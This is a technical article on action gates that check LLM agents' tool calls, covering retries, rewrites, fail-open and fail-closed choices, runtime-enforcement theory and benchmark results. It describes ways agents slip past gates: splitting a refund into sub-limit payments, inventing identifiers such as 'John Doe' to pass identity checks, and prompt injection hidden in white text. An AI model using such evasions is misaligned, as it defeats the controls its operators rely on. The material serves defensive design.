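# Fallbacks and arbitration for rejected actions in LLM agents

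## What an action gate does and what can follow a rejection

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The model chooses from a set of tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "send an email". An action gate is code that checks each proposed action before it can run. A fallback is whatever the gate does instead of running a rejected action as proposed. The gate may refuse the action and let the model try again, alter the action, wait for a person, take a tool away, end the run, or reverse steps that have already taken effect. If several rules reject the same action and call for different fallbacks, the gate also needs arbitration, a procedure for deciding which fallback takes effect.

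### The agent loop and the place of the gate

A customer-support agent might have three tools, which read tickets, issue refunds and send email. The developer's software gives the model its instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool. The model responds with either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as the refund function with an order number, an amount and a bank account. The tool call is only text, so no money moves until the software reads it and runs the function. The software then adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses the updated conversation to produce its next call or final reply. This repeats until the task ends.

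The gate sits between the request and its execution. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe this arrangement as propose, decide, execute. The model proposes an action, a policy checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed proposal into the real call. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, a proxy named ARM. ARM forwards a call to the tool server only if every policy layer allows it, and then returns the result to the agent. Otherwise, ARM records the denial and returns an error.

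Developers seldom have to build the hook that runs an action gate. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists places where common agent frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Claude Code, run a developer's code before a tool call and wait for the result. Because the framework controls these hooks, the gate can still block a forbidden call after an attacker has manipulated the model into requesting it.

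The actions a gate can stop depend on where it sits, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues for enforcement in general. A gate on tool calls can check the refund function's name and arguments, but not what the function does once it is running. *AgentBouncer* (2026) places its gate lower, at the system calls a running program makes to the operating system, so it can block one harmful operation inside a tool while the harmless ones proceed. If refunds can also be issued by editing the payments database directly, a gate on the refund tool won't stop those refunds. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, list this kind of bypass among their eight failure modes and exclude it from what their controller guarantees.

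### Check, verdict and response

The phrase "the gate blocked the call" combines a check, a verdict and a response. The gate checks the call, usually along with some context. The check produces a verdict, such as "over the limit", and the response is what the gate does about that verdict. A verdict that causes a response is called a trigger, and a rule pairs a trigger with a response.

The distinction matters because the same verdict can reasonably lead to different responses. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, parsers, evaluators and people first turn unstructured material into logged facts and scores. A separate controller, which makes no model calls itself, then maps those values to one of seven interventions. If an evaluator finds that the records give weak support to the agent's assessment of a case, the controller lets a reversible action go ahead under monitoring but sends an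 irreversible one to a reviewer.

Many gates have far fewer possible outputs. The decision function in *Agentao* (2026) takes the tool, its arguments, the state of the run and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. PROMPT already specifies a response, which is to ask for confirmation. DENY blocks the call but doesn't specify what the model learns about the refusal or whether it may try again. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists this limited output as one of five reasons why existing policy engines don't extend to agents, because a yes-or-no answer cannot express "change the arguments" or "roll back what has already happened".

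Checks are either deterministic or semantic, and the difference affects how much a response should rely on them. A deterministic check is ordinary code that gives the same verdict for the same input. Anthropic's documentation of hooks for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives the example of a short script that reads each proposed shell command and denies any that contains `rm -rf`, the usual way to delete a directory and everything in it. A semantic check judges meaning or intent, usually with a classifier or a second language model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call, before it runs, for signs of mass deletion, theft of sensitive data or malicious code. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this classifier also blocks actions that go beyond the task or appear to be driven by hostile content.

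A deterministic check can still be wrong. A script that looks only for the string `rm -rf` will always pass `rm -r -f`, which deletes the same files, though the developer can easily reproduce this mistake and test for it. A semantic check might catch the variant and might also work out whether the user wanted the folder deleted, but its errors are harder to predict. Bhattarai and Vu argue that any learned filter that reads an attacker's text can be fooled by some text, because the attacker writes the material the filter judges. They sketch a proof that the probability of failure is above zero, but the actual probability has to be measured, and it limits what a semantic check can safely trigger.

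Some gates use both a preset profile and a language model. In *AgentBouncer*, the profile decides the requests it covers and the model decides the rest. The gate stores the model's decisions and reuses them when the same request comes up again in the run, which keeps decisions consistent but also repeats any mistakes.

### The possible responses

A gate that has rejected a call can do any of the following.

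- Block-and-revise: the gate refuses the call, tells the model why, and lets it propose another.
- Rewrite: the gate replaces the call, or some of its arguments, with a permitted version and runs that.
- Pause: the gate saves the state of the run and suspends it until a person or another authority decides.
- Revocation: the gate withdraws a tool or credential from the agent for a stated scope and time.
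- Stop: the gate ends the run, finished or not.
- Undo: the gate reverses, or compensates for, the effects of earlier calls.

Developers can specify most of these fallbacks in advance. A deterministic fallback is one that code alone selects and carries out, such as rewriting an action to a set limit, revocation, or stopping the run. Undoing an action qualifies only if somebody has written the reverse operation, and some actions, such as sending an email, have none. Code can also start a pause, but a person usually makes the decision that ends it.

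In block-and-revise, code enforces the refusal and the model chooses what to do next. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, a guardrail model returns a short explanation with each refusal, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The model also keeps some choice, though less, after a rewrite or a revocation, because the run continues and the model picks the next call from whatever is still available.

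Products often respond to a rejection in stages. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks a call, Claude first looks for another approach. If Claude keeps proposing blocked actions, the system eventually asks the user.

What happens after a call is blocked can matter as much as the block itself. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports 13 runs in which a defence blocked an unauthorised call, and in 12 of them the agent later completed an authorised equivalent. The same defence also blocked nine legitimate calls, and none of those nine runs recovered the authorised result. A count of blocked calls would not show this difference. The numbers are small, however, and come from one defence under one test condition.

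### What researchers have studied

Most of the research concerns the check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. It classes 15 as verification, which covers whether a plan satisfies a rule, and 10 as enforcement, which covers what happens when it doesn't. It calls enforcement after a violation "comparatively understudied". The count of 10 is, if anything, too high, since two of those studies train the model to behave better and have no rejected call to respond to.

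The range of responses is also narrow. Dantas and colleagues report that every enforcement system in the set except one blocks the action, logs it and continues, or aborts the task. The exception, Agent-C, constrains the model's output during generation so that a compliant tool call replaces the violating one. This summary is slightly too broad, since their survey also describes AgentSpec, whose rules can redirect an action, and LogicGuard, which feeds constraints back to the acting model. But they found no system that works out a safe alternative for the next stretch of the plan and continues towards the goal.

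A single reviewer did the survey's original screening. Its systematic search ended on 29 May 2026, and a repeat search in September found 11 eligible records missing from its set of 38. Newer work pays more attention to the response. *Think Before You Act* (2026) cites a system that uses executable checks to select among interventions, and Tallam proposes six alternatives to allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back.

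So far these are mostly designs. Tallam measured the core of the policy engine and left a trial with live agents for later. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which their controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for the one that had already gone through. They do not claim that the controller is effective in production. The blocking figures in other papers cannot supply the missing evidence, because *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that blocking an event and repairing its effects are different outcomes.

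### When the check itself fails

If a check crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, the gate has no verdict. A fail-closed gate then refuses the action, while a fail-open gate allows it. The same choice arises when the agent runs out of attempts. *OSGuard* fails closed in that case, ending the episode as a failure if the guardrail approves no proposal within the limit.

Developers can easily misjudge what happens when the gate itself fails. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code hook that crashes or times out before a tool call generally doesn't block the call, which continues to the ordinary permission steps. If the path to a policy script is mistyped, the script therefore never runs and blocks nothing. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, doesn't. To make the gate fail closed, a developer has to set the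 `onFailure` option to "block". In Anthropic's separate Agent SDK, by contrast, callback hooks block the call when they time out.

Security engineers have long preferred to fail closed. Tallam traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for secure systems, which include fail-safe defaults. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed for sensitive cybersecurity work when a review times out or is unavailable. The drawback is that an outage in the checker also halts legitimate work. If the gate fails open instead, an outage removes the protection, and an attacker may be able to cause one. A gate that fails closed blocks the call, but it must still choose whether to return an error to the model, pause for a person or end the run.

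### A refund that sets off three rules

Suppose the support agent reads a ticket with an attachment and proposes a refund of $900, payable to a bank account that someone changed that morning. Three of the gate's rules apply to the call.

| Rule | Trigger | Kind of check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The refund exceeds $200 | Deterministic | Rewrite the amount to $200 |
| B | The destination account changed recently | Deterministic | Pause for a person |
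| C | The request seems to come from instructions planted in an attachment | Semantic | Revoke the refund tool |

Rule A needs only the arguments of the call. Rule B also requires looking up the account's history, much as the controller does in an insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues. An agent approves a $4,800 payout under a $5,000 limit, but a revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before the money is sent, so the controller holds the payment for senior review. Rule C guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of white text on a white page, which a model can read but a person can't see. A simple comparison of values can't show whether the attachment prompted this refund, so Rule C relies on a classifier, which may be mistaken.

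All three rules fire. Rule A alone would immediately send $200 to an account that may belong to a thief. Rule B would send nothing until a person answers, and it doesn't specify whether that person should decide on $900 or $200. Rule C would remove the tool needed to issue an approved refund, so an honest customer would lose the refund if the classifier has misread an innocent attachment.

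## Blocking the action and letting the model try again

Although none of the three rules on the $900 refund uses block-and-revise, many gates give the model a second attempt by default, mainly because this is easy to implement. The agent loop already passes the result of each tool call back to the model, so it can pass back a refusal the same way, without any retraining. The developer also doesn't need to know what the right action would have been. A rule against paying into newly changed accounts takes a few lines of code, but working out what this customer should get instead might require the order history, the refund policy and another question to the customer, which is the agent's job.

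### From refusal to new proposal

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the whole cycle. An airline customer wants to cancel a flight for a full refund and claims to have booked it ten hours ago. The agent looks up the reservation and proposes the refund. Before the call runs, a verifier, which is the same language model under a different prompt, compares it with the airline's rules. It rejects the refund because the record shows a basic-economy ticket without insurance, booked more than 24 hours earlier. The software tells the agent that the action was blocked and asks for another. The agent then proposes a message explaining why the ticket isn't refundable. The customer insists, but the agent keeps to the record and finally hands the conversation to a human, which the benchmark counts as a success.

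How well a retry works depends largely on the reason the gate returns. *Think Before You Act* describes JevAct, a gate that combines checks in code with a separate judge model. When JevAct flags a call, it returns a list of violations with instructions for the agent to correct the call, get missing information from the user or explain why it can't do what the user wants. It then deletes the flagged proposal and shows the feedback for only one model call, so that old criticism doesn't pile up in the conversation. The agent may resubmit the call if it still considers it correct.

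A reason can also help the model get round the rule. If the gate answers the $900 proposal with "refund exceeds the $200 limit", the model may tell the customer that a larger refund needs approval. Or it may split the $900 into five refunds of $200 or less, each of which passes a rule that checks one amount at a time. The developer can prevent this by making the rule add up all refunds on the same order. Block-and-revise has a different weakness with Rule C, which looks for planted instructions, because the attachment stays in the conversation after the call is refused and the model reads it again before its next proposal.

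For these reasons, block-and-revise isn't a deterministic fallback, even when the check is plain code. After the refusal, the model may ask a question, find a permitted route, give up, repeat itself or look for another tool with the same effect. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) point out that their gates guarantee that a particular forbidden action won't happen, but not that the agent will complete the task. Most designs also limit the number of attempts, because a model can keep proposing the same refused call.

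### A verifier that shares the agent's model

Sah and colleagues measured how blocking actions affects the task as a whole. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy and calls tools that change a database. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each for every combination of two small open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 episodes. In the baseline, every call runs as soon as the model proposes it. In Triad, the same model plans each step, proposes an action and verifies that action. Triad-Safety is the same except that the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules. In both Triad set-ups, a rejected action goes back to the model with the verifier's criticism, and the model gets up to three attempts per turn.

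An episode succeeds if the database ends in the expected state. Sah and colleagues call a success safe if the agent broke no rules along the way, and unsafe otherwise. They count three kinds of violation: changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, and using invented data, such as a made-up customer number. The table shows the results as percentages.

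| Model and domain | Success, baseline | Safe success, baseline | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals. Yet safe success stayed under 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and set-up, and was only 5.3% in the other (GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with Triad). They conclude that the agent can't find a compliant alternative even when the verifier detects a violation. The recovery rate, meaning success in episodes with at least one intervention, was 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks and near zero in retail.

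The near-zero recovery figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail comes from only three safety rejections, and the matching airline figure, 32%, from 25. In a broader count in the same paper, the model recovered after about 17% of policy rejections in retail. The agents also did poorly when nothing was rejected. Among episodes with no tool error, 21.3% succeeded without a rejection and 18.7% with one. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that most of the agents that failed after a block would have failed without one. Success fell to 7.7% in episodes with both a rejection and a tool error.

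Poor recovery also seems unlikely to explain the lack of safe successes. When the agent reached the limit of three rejections in a turn, the software accepted its last proposal anyway. This happened in 28 episodes, only one of which succeeded. Going by the published rates, the set-ups with a verifier produced nearly 290 unsafe successes. Forced acceptance can explain at most one of these, so in nearly all the others the verifier must have failed to block the violation.

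The main reason is probably the invented identifiers, which make up over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail. In one baseline episode, a customer doesn't want to share personal details, so the agent looks up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the benchmark's tool accepts this as identification. The verifier would probably have passed the call too, because Sah and colleagues instruct it to approve any tool that searches for data, since the agent needs such a search to establish identity. With so many violations getting through, the 94% interception rate makes sense only if it excludes most of the invented identifiers. The researchers recommend a check in code that rejects any identifier with no source earlier in the session.

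The "verifier tax" of the title is the extra computation. The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, Triad-Safety raised the average from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per episode. Some of the increase comes from the planning step, which runs whether or not the verifier rejects anything, so blocking alone adds less.

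### Checks in code

Reddy and colleagues got a much better result from block-and-revise with deterministic checks. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the tools enforce very little. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

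The researchers added four checks, each a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database. They test whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before writing to it. Each check either allows the call or returns a structured reason for refusing it, and the agent can then replan. If a check crashes, the call goes through.

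Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement came mostly from the 26 of 50 tasks on which a check fired, where success rose 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose 5.0 points, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

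Almost all of this came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, none of them in the benchmark's reference solution. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were in the reference solution. The researchers wrote the checks from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks, without a held-out set.

Some refusals did not help the agent complete its task. On one task, the gate kept giving the agent the same rejection, and all five runs failed. Still, the gate kept the forbidden change out of the database, and the agent would have made that change without it.

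### Why the results differ

The two papers count success differently. Reddy and colleagues check only the final database, so an agent that invented an identifier along the way could still pass. The closest measure in *The Verifier Tax* is the overall success rate, which includes both safe and unsafe successes. Adding a verifier changed that rate by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. The stricter definition of safe success therefore explains the very low safe-success figures, but not why blocking failed to help.

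The work left for the agent after a refusal explains more. In the airline tasks of Reddy and colleagues, the forbidden action is often what ruins the outcome. If a booking isn't eligible for cancellation, the correct final state is a booking that still exists, so once the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent only has to accept the refusal. On one task, where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation, agents with the gate succeeded in 16 runs out of 16, while agents without it succeeded in at most one. When Sah and colleagues' verifier stops an agent for skipping the identity check, the agent still has to get the missing details from the customer and then complete the original request.

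The checks also used different evidence. Reddy and colleagues' functions read the booking record directly, so a customer's false account can't affect them. The verifier in *The Verifier Tax* is the same model that proposed the action and reads much the same conversation, so it is likely to make some of the same mistakes. Sah and colleagues report that it also mistook harmless identity lookups for calls that change data. Such a false rejection uses up one of the agent's attempts and gives it a misleading reason to act on.

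In retail, neither approach helped. Reddy and colleagues found that the retail tools already reject most forbidden calls and return an error, so a gate has little to add. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 57.8% with their gate and 62.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. They trace most of the drop to a bug that made the gate reject corrected calls the tool would have accepted. This bug is particularly harmful for block-and-revise, because the model makes the required correction and is blocked again.

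The studies also differ in their models, simulated customers and benchmark versions, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes. *Think Before You Act* comes closer to isolating the effect of the check, because it varies the check while keeping the agent the same. With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, success was 50% without a gate, 57% with the judge model's questions alone, 68% with the code checks alone and 72% with both. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so the small differences mean little, but the order is consistent with the code checks producing most of the improvement.

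The same experiment included a placebo that flagged every write once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. GPT-4.1 stayed at 50%, which suggests that a second attempt helps it only when it comes with a reason to change the action. For GPT-OSS-120B, however, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 32% to 42% with the full gate, and by just as much when the flags were random. Developers therefore need a placebo comparison to tell whether the check itself caused an improvement.

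### Recovery in stronger models

The models in *The Verifier Tax* have 9 and 20 billion parameters, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may recover better. Some evidence supports this. With GPT-5.2, Reddy and colleagues' gate raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. On the 18 tasks where a check fired, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, a larger gain than the 19.2 points for GPT-4o-mini. However, the experiment used only five runs per task and was not repeated, and the 95% interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gate also made results worse on three of the tasks where it fired.

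*Think Before You Act* tested newer models. On technical-support tasks for a telecoms company, JevAct raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 74.6% to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 53.5% to 68.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the 50 airline tasks, where the gate checks for forbidden changes, Opus 4.6 went from 72% to 76%, a gain of two tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 68% to 66%, a loss of one task.

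The telecoms results are less relevant to a rejected refund than they look. The most common failure in telecoms is giving up too early, and JevAct has a check that stops the agent from handing the customer over while troubleshooting steps remain. After that check blocks a handover, the agent can recover by trying the next step on a list, which is easier than finding a permitted alternative to a forbidden action. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. These figures compare whole systems with and without a gate, so they don't show how often a model recovered from a particular refusal.

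Stronger models seem to need fewer refusals, so refusals add time and tokens to their runs less often. JevAct sent back 1.44 proposals per telecoms run with GPT-4.1 and 0.10 with Opus 5.5.

### When the attempts run out

How many attempts to allow depends on whether the next one is likely to be different. If each attempt independently passes the check with probability p, the expected number of attempts until one passes is 1/p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.2, three attempts all fail about half the time, while 32 attempts almost never do. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) relies on repeated attempts for maths problems. A small model proposes one reasoning step at a time, a verifier scores it, and the model draws again at random until a step passes or it has made 32 attempts.

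Agents that call tools may not get this benefit. Sah and colleagues ran theirs at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. In the 28 episodes that hit the limit of three rejections, the verifier gave the same reason all three times. Otherwise the agent usually got past the verifier on its next try, as over 95% of the 2,414 streaks of rejections were only one rejection long. The researchers therefore expect little from raising the limit to five or ten. *Think Before You Act* offers weak support for this, since allowing one revision instead of two lowered GPT-4.1's success on airline tasks only from 72% to 68% in a single run. One or two revisions seem to be enough, and what the gate does afterwards matters more.

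*The Verifier Tax* accepts the last proposal, which is fail-open. This is reasonable in an experiment, because the researchers can see how the episode would have ended and still count any resulting violation. When they recalculated the results as if the third rejection had ended the episode, the number of successes fell by only one. In a live system, however, an agent could get the $900 refund paid by proposing it three times. The method suits checks that only give advice, such as one on the tone of a message.

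JevAct also fails open. After two flagged writes, or one flagged attempt to hand the customer over, it runs the next proposal without checking it. The second flag on a write comes with an instruction to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again, so the unchecked proposal may well be a harmless message, but it could also be the same refund or a worse one. The design is meant to keep a mistaken check from blocking the agent forever. That makes sense when the check is often wrong and the action is easy to correct, but neither condition holds for a payment limit written in code.

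Ending the run, as *OSGuard* does, is the fail-closed choice. It suits irreversible actions, where a wrong step does more harm than unfinished work. But a false rejection then makes the whole task fail. A gate can bring in a person instead of ending the run, as Claude Code's auto mode eventually does.

*LATTS* compares four ways to continue after the last failed try. The system can stop and return "I don't know", keep the highest-scoring rejected step, go back one step and redo it, or restart the whole solution. A cap on these fallbacks prevents endless loops. On 500 maths problems with a strict verifier, going back one step gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. Restarting was less accurate and used more compute, while stopping and keeping the best rejected step used little compute but were less accurate. Keeping the best rejected step is fail-open, since it uses a step the verifier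 rejected. An agent can use the go-back method only for steps without outside effects, because deleting a refund from the conversation doesn't bring the money back.

After rejecting a call, a system can run a fixed default action instead of stopping abruptly. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, do this when a model's output doesn't match the required format. The system asks the model once more and, if that fails too, runs an action chosen in advance for the task. In one test, a standard puzzle, the agent must open one of two doors and avoid the tiger behind the other. The default is to listen, which loses 1 point, while opening the wrong door loses 100. They also log how often the default runs, so that the average score doesn't obscure heavy reliance on it.

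*Node-as-Agent* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in a system that sorts scientific papers by topic. The system replaces an invalid action with either no action or a prediction of the paper's topic. Only the no-action option is deterministic, because the prediction still comes from the model. A fallback prediction can also be valid and still be poor. In a late version of the system, all 33 fallbacks in a test batch produced a usable topic label. But across 45 recorded cases, the model predicted "Theory" 13 times and "Rule Learning" only twice, and the researchers attribute this to the model relying on its training when it had no evidence about the paper.

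Both systems use these defaults for malformed output rather than forbidden actions, but the method works for either. It is fail-closed as long as the default is harmless in every situation where it might run. After a second refusal, the support agent's gate could pay nothing and send the customer a fixed message saying that the refund is waiting for review. For that message to be true, the gate must also send the case to someone who can decide it.

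## Rewriting the action before it runs

In a rewrite, the gate's code supplies a permitted action instead of relying on the model to find one, as block-and-revise does. Rule A, for example, changes the refund from $900 to $200 and runs it. This saves a model call and avoids repeated refusals. But the code changes the action without any information about why the agent chose it, and the agent may not be told about the change.

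Much of the theory is older than LLM agents and comes from the field of runtime enforcement. It covers which rules a monitor can enforce by altering a program's actions, and what counts as altering them correctly.

### Stopping a program and editing its actions

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program one step at a time and end it just before it breaks a rule. He described the rules as security automata, which move between states as they read the program's actions. If the automaton has no move from its current state for the next action, the monitor ends the program. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows sending. The first time the program reads a file, the automaton switches to a second state, which has no move for sending.

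These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Once a run has broken such a rule, nothing the program does later can undo the violation. In another of Schneider's examples, the monitor prevents a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

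Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated the monitor as something that transforms a sequence of actions. They defined four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only end the program, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can add actions or end the program, but can't drop single actions.
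- An edit automaton can do all of these.

An edit automaton can therefore replace an action by dropping it and inserting another. Rule A does this when it clamps the refund, changing an out-of-range amount to the nearest permitted value.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. A monitor could achieve soundness alone by blocking everything, or transparency alone by blocking nothing. Transparency depends on which runs count as having the same meaning. Closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, but paying a refund twice isn't equivalent to paying it once.

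In their market example, anyone who takes some apples must pay for the same number. When a program proposes `take(3)`, a monitor that can only stop the program must either allow the action or stop the program immediately, before any payment appears. An edit automaton can hold the action back until it sees the next one.

| What the program proposes | Monitor that allows `take(3)` | Monitor that stops at `take(3)` | Edit automaton |
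|---|---|---|---|
| `take(3)`, then `pay(3)` | Both actions run | Nothing runs, and an honest purchase fails | Both actions run |
| `take(3)`, then nothing | The apples go unpaid | Nothing runs | Nothing runs |

Only the edit automaton gets both cases right. It holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases the whole sequence. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for any rule that a program can check on a single run.

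The extra power comes from holding actions back until the monitor has seen later ones. If the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before it sees the next, and the program can propose actions in any order, all four kinds of automaton can enforce exactly the safety properties. Schneider similarly calls substituting an acceptable step "not materially different" from ending the program. Under these conditions, editing lets the program continue after a violation but doesn't let the monitor enforce more rules.

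### Tool calls need results

An LLM agent usually can't wait in this way. The model needs the result of one tool call before it proposes the next, so a gate can't hold back a refund while monitoring the agent's later actions. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, points out that many real programs have this requirement and that earlier models of enforcement left it out.

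In 2010, Ligatti and Reddy presented mandatory results automata, which can change both the action that a program proposes and the result that comes back. In their example, a program asks for a list of files. The automaton passes on the request, receives the names `foo.txt` and `.hidden`, and returns only `foo.txt`. These automata can do more than truncation automata but less than edit automata, because they can't look arbitrarily far ahead.

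This model fits an action gate well. The gate can still delay a refund, but it has to return something in the meantime, such as a notice that the refund is pending. If the gate rewrites a call, it can also change the result so that the output sent to the LLM includes what actually ran.

Several replacements for a forbidden call can satisfy both soundness and transparency. Under a $200 limit, a gate could change the $900 refund to $200, $1 or nothing. Each option obeys the rule and leaves refunds already within the limit unchanged. Choosing among them requires another criterion, usually to change the action as little as possible.

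### Shields and safety filters

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, a shield monitors the actions a controller proposes and overrides them if necessary (*Follow the STARs*, 2025). It intervenes only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate its specification eventually. This often means acting early, because a car travelling too fast towards a wall may lose the ability to stop in time long before it hits the wall.

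Safety filters in control engineering work on a similar principle. Let p be the proposed action, x the current state of the system, S(x) the set of actions that are safe in that state, and d a measure of the distance between two actions. The filter runs

a* = argmin d(a, p), over all a in S(x),

which means the safe action with the smallest distance from the proposed one. If p is already safe, the distance is zero and the filter changes nothing. Such a filter is sound if S(x) really contains only safe actions, and it is transparent because it leaves safe proposals alone.

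A control barrier function is one way to define S(x). For a cart that is h metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, the filter requires v ≤ k·h for some constant k, so the cart has to slow down as it gets closer. With k at 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, and 0.5 at a distance of 1 metre. At 4 metres, the filter reduces a command of 3 metres per second to 2, but leaves a command of 1 unchanged. The cart never reaches the wall, provided that it responds as the model predicts.

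The nearest safe action is easy to define for a steering angle. If the safe range runs from 10 degrees left to 15 degrees right and the controller proposes 25 degrees right, the nearest safe angle is 15 degrees right. It is a reasonable substitute because a small change in the angle changes the car's path only slightly over the next moment. But there may be more than one nearest safe angle. With an obstacle straight ahead, 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right may be equally close to a proposal of zero, and the filter needs a fixed rule for choosing one rather than averaging them, which would steer the car into the obstacle.

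Emails have no comparable measure of distance. Deleting "not" from "We have not approved your refund" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning. Changing one letter of the address may send the message to a stranger. A learned measure of semantic similarity could handle some of these cases, but its errors would then affect the rewrite. There is also no formula defining the set of acceptable emails for the filter to search.

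A refund has a numerical amount, so the nearest permitted value to $900 is exactly $200. Paying that $200 can still be worse than refusing the call, for example if the customer is owed nothing.

Shields also depend on a model of what actions lead to, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) names as the main weakness of its method. Shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in all the paper's experiments, but somebody first had to supply an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when. Those learners also trained with the shield in place, whereas an LLM agent normally hasn't been trained with the gate that corrects it.

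Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the environments of LLM agents violate the assumption of known dynamics. This seems right for an agent that can write to anyone about anything, but less convincing for a single tool with a narrow effect. A developer can say exactly how a refund changes an order's balance, even if nobody can predict how the customer will react to the agent's next email.

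### Kinds of rewrite for tool calls

Most rewrites of tool calls change a number, remove something, send the effect somewhere safer or use another tool.

| Rewrite | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp a number | Cut a search from 10,000 results to 100 | Part of the action may be useless or harmful on its own |
| Remove part of the call | Drop an outside address from an email | The rest may refer to the missing part |
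| Redirect the effect | Save an email as a draft | The agent may continue as if the email had gone out |
| Substitute a tool | Move a file to the trash instead of deleting it | The new tool may need different arguments or return a different result |

Clamping works well when a smaller version of the action is still useful and no more dangerous. A shorter list of search results usually meets both conditions. But if the gate shrinks only one of two trades meant to offset each other, it exposes the agent's owner to a risk that running both in full or refusing both would have avoided.

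Removing a recipient is safe only if the email still makes sense without them. An email that begins "I have copied in your bank" becomes false if the gate drops the bank's address. If the forbidden address was the only one, the email has no recipient left and the gate has to refuse the call.

A redirect keeps the whole proposed action, so a person can inspect it later and perhaps approve it. It works less well when the agent's later steps depend on the action's effect. If the gate sends a database write to a test copy but lets the agent read from the live database, the agent will find its change missing and may try again. To avoid this, the gate must also redirect the later reads.

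Substituting a tool takes the most preparation, because the developer has to translate one set of arguments into another. The gate may not have everything it needs. Ligatti and colleagues describe a monitor that can't insert an action because it can't produce a secret key.

*Interventions*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework Strands Agents, shows how developers can implement rewrites. Developers write pieces of code called handlers, which the framework runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call. A handler can respond with Transform, which carries a function that changes the call in place. In the documentation's example, the function replaces each US social security number in the body of an outgoing email with "[REDACTED]". Handlers that run later receive the changed email.

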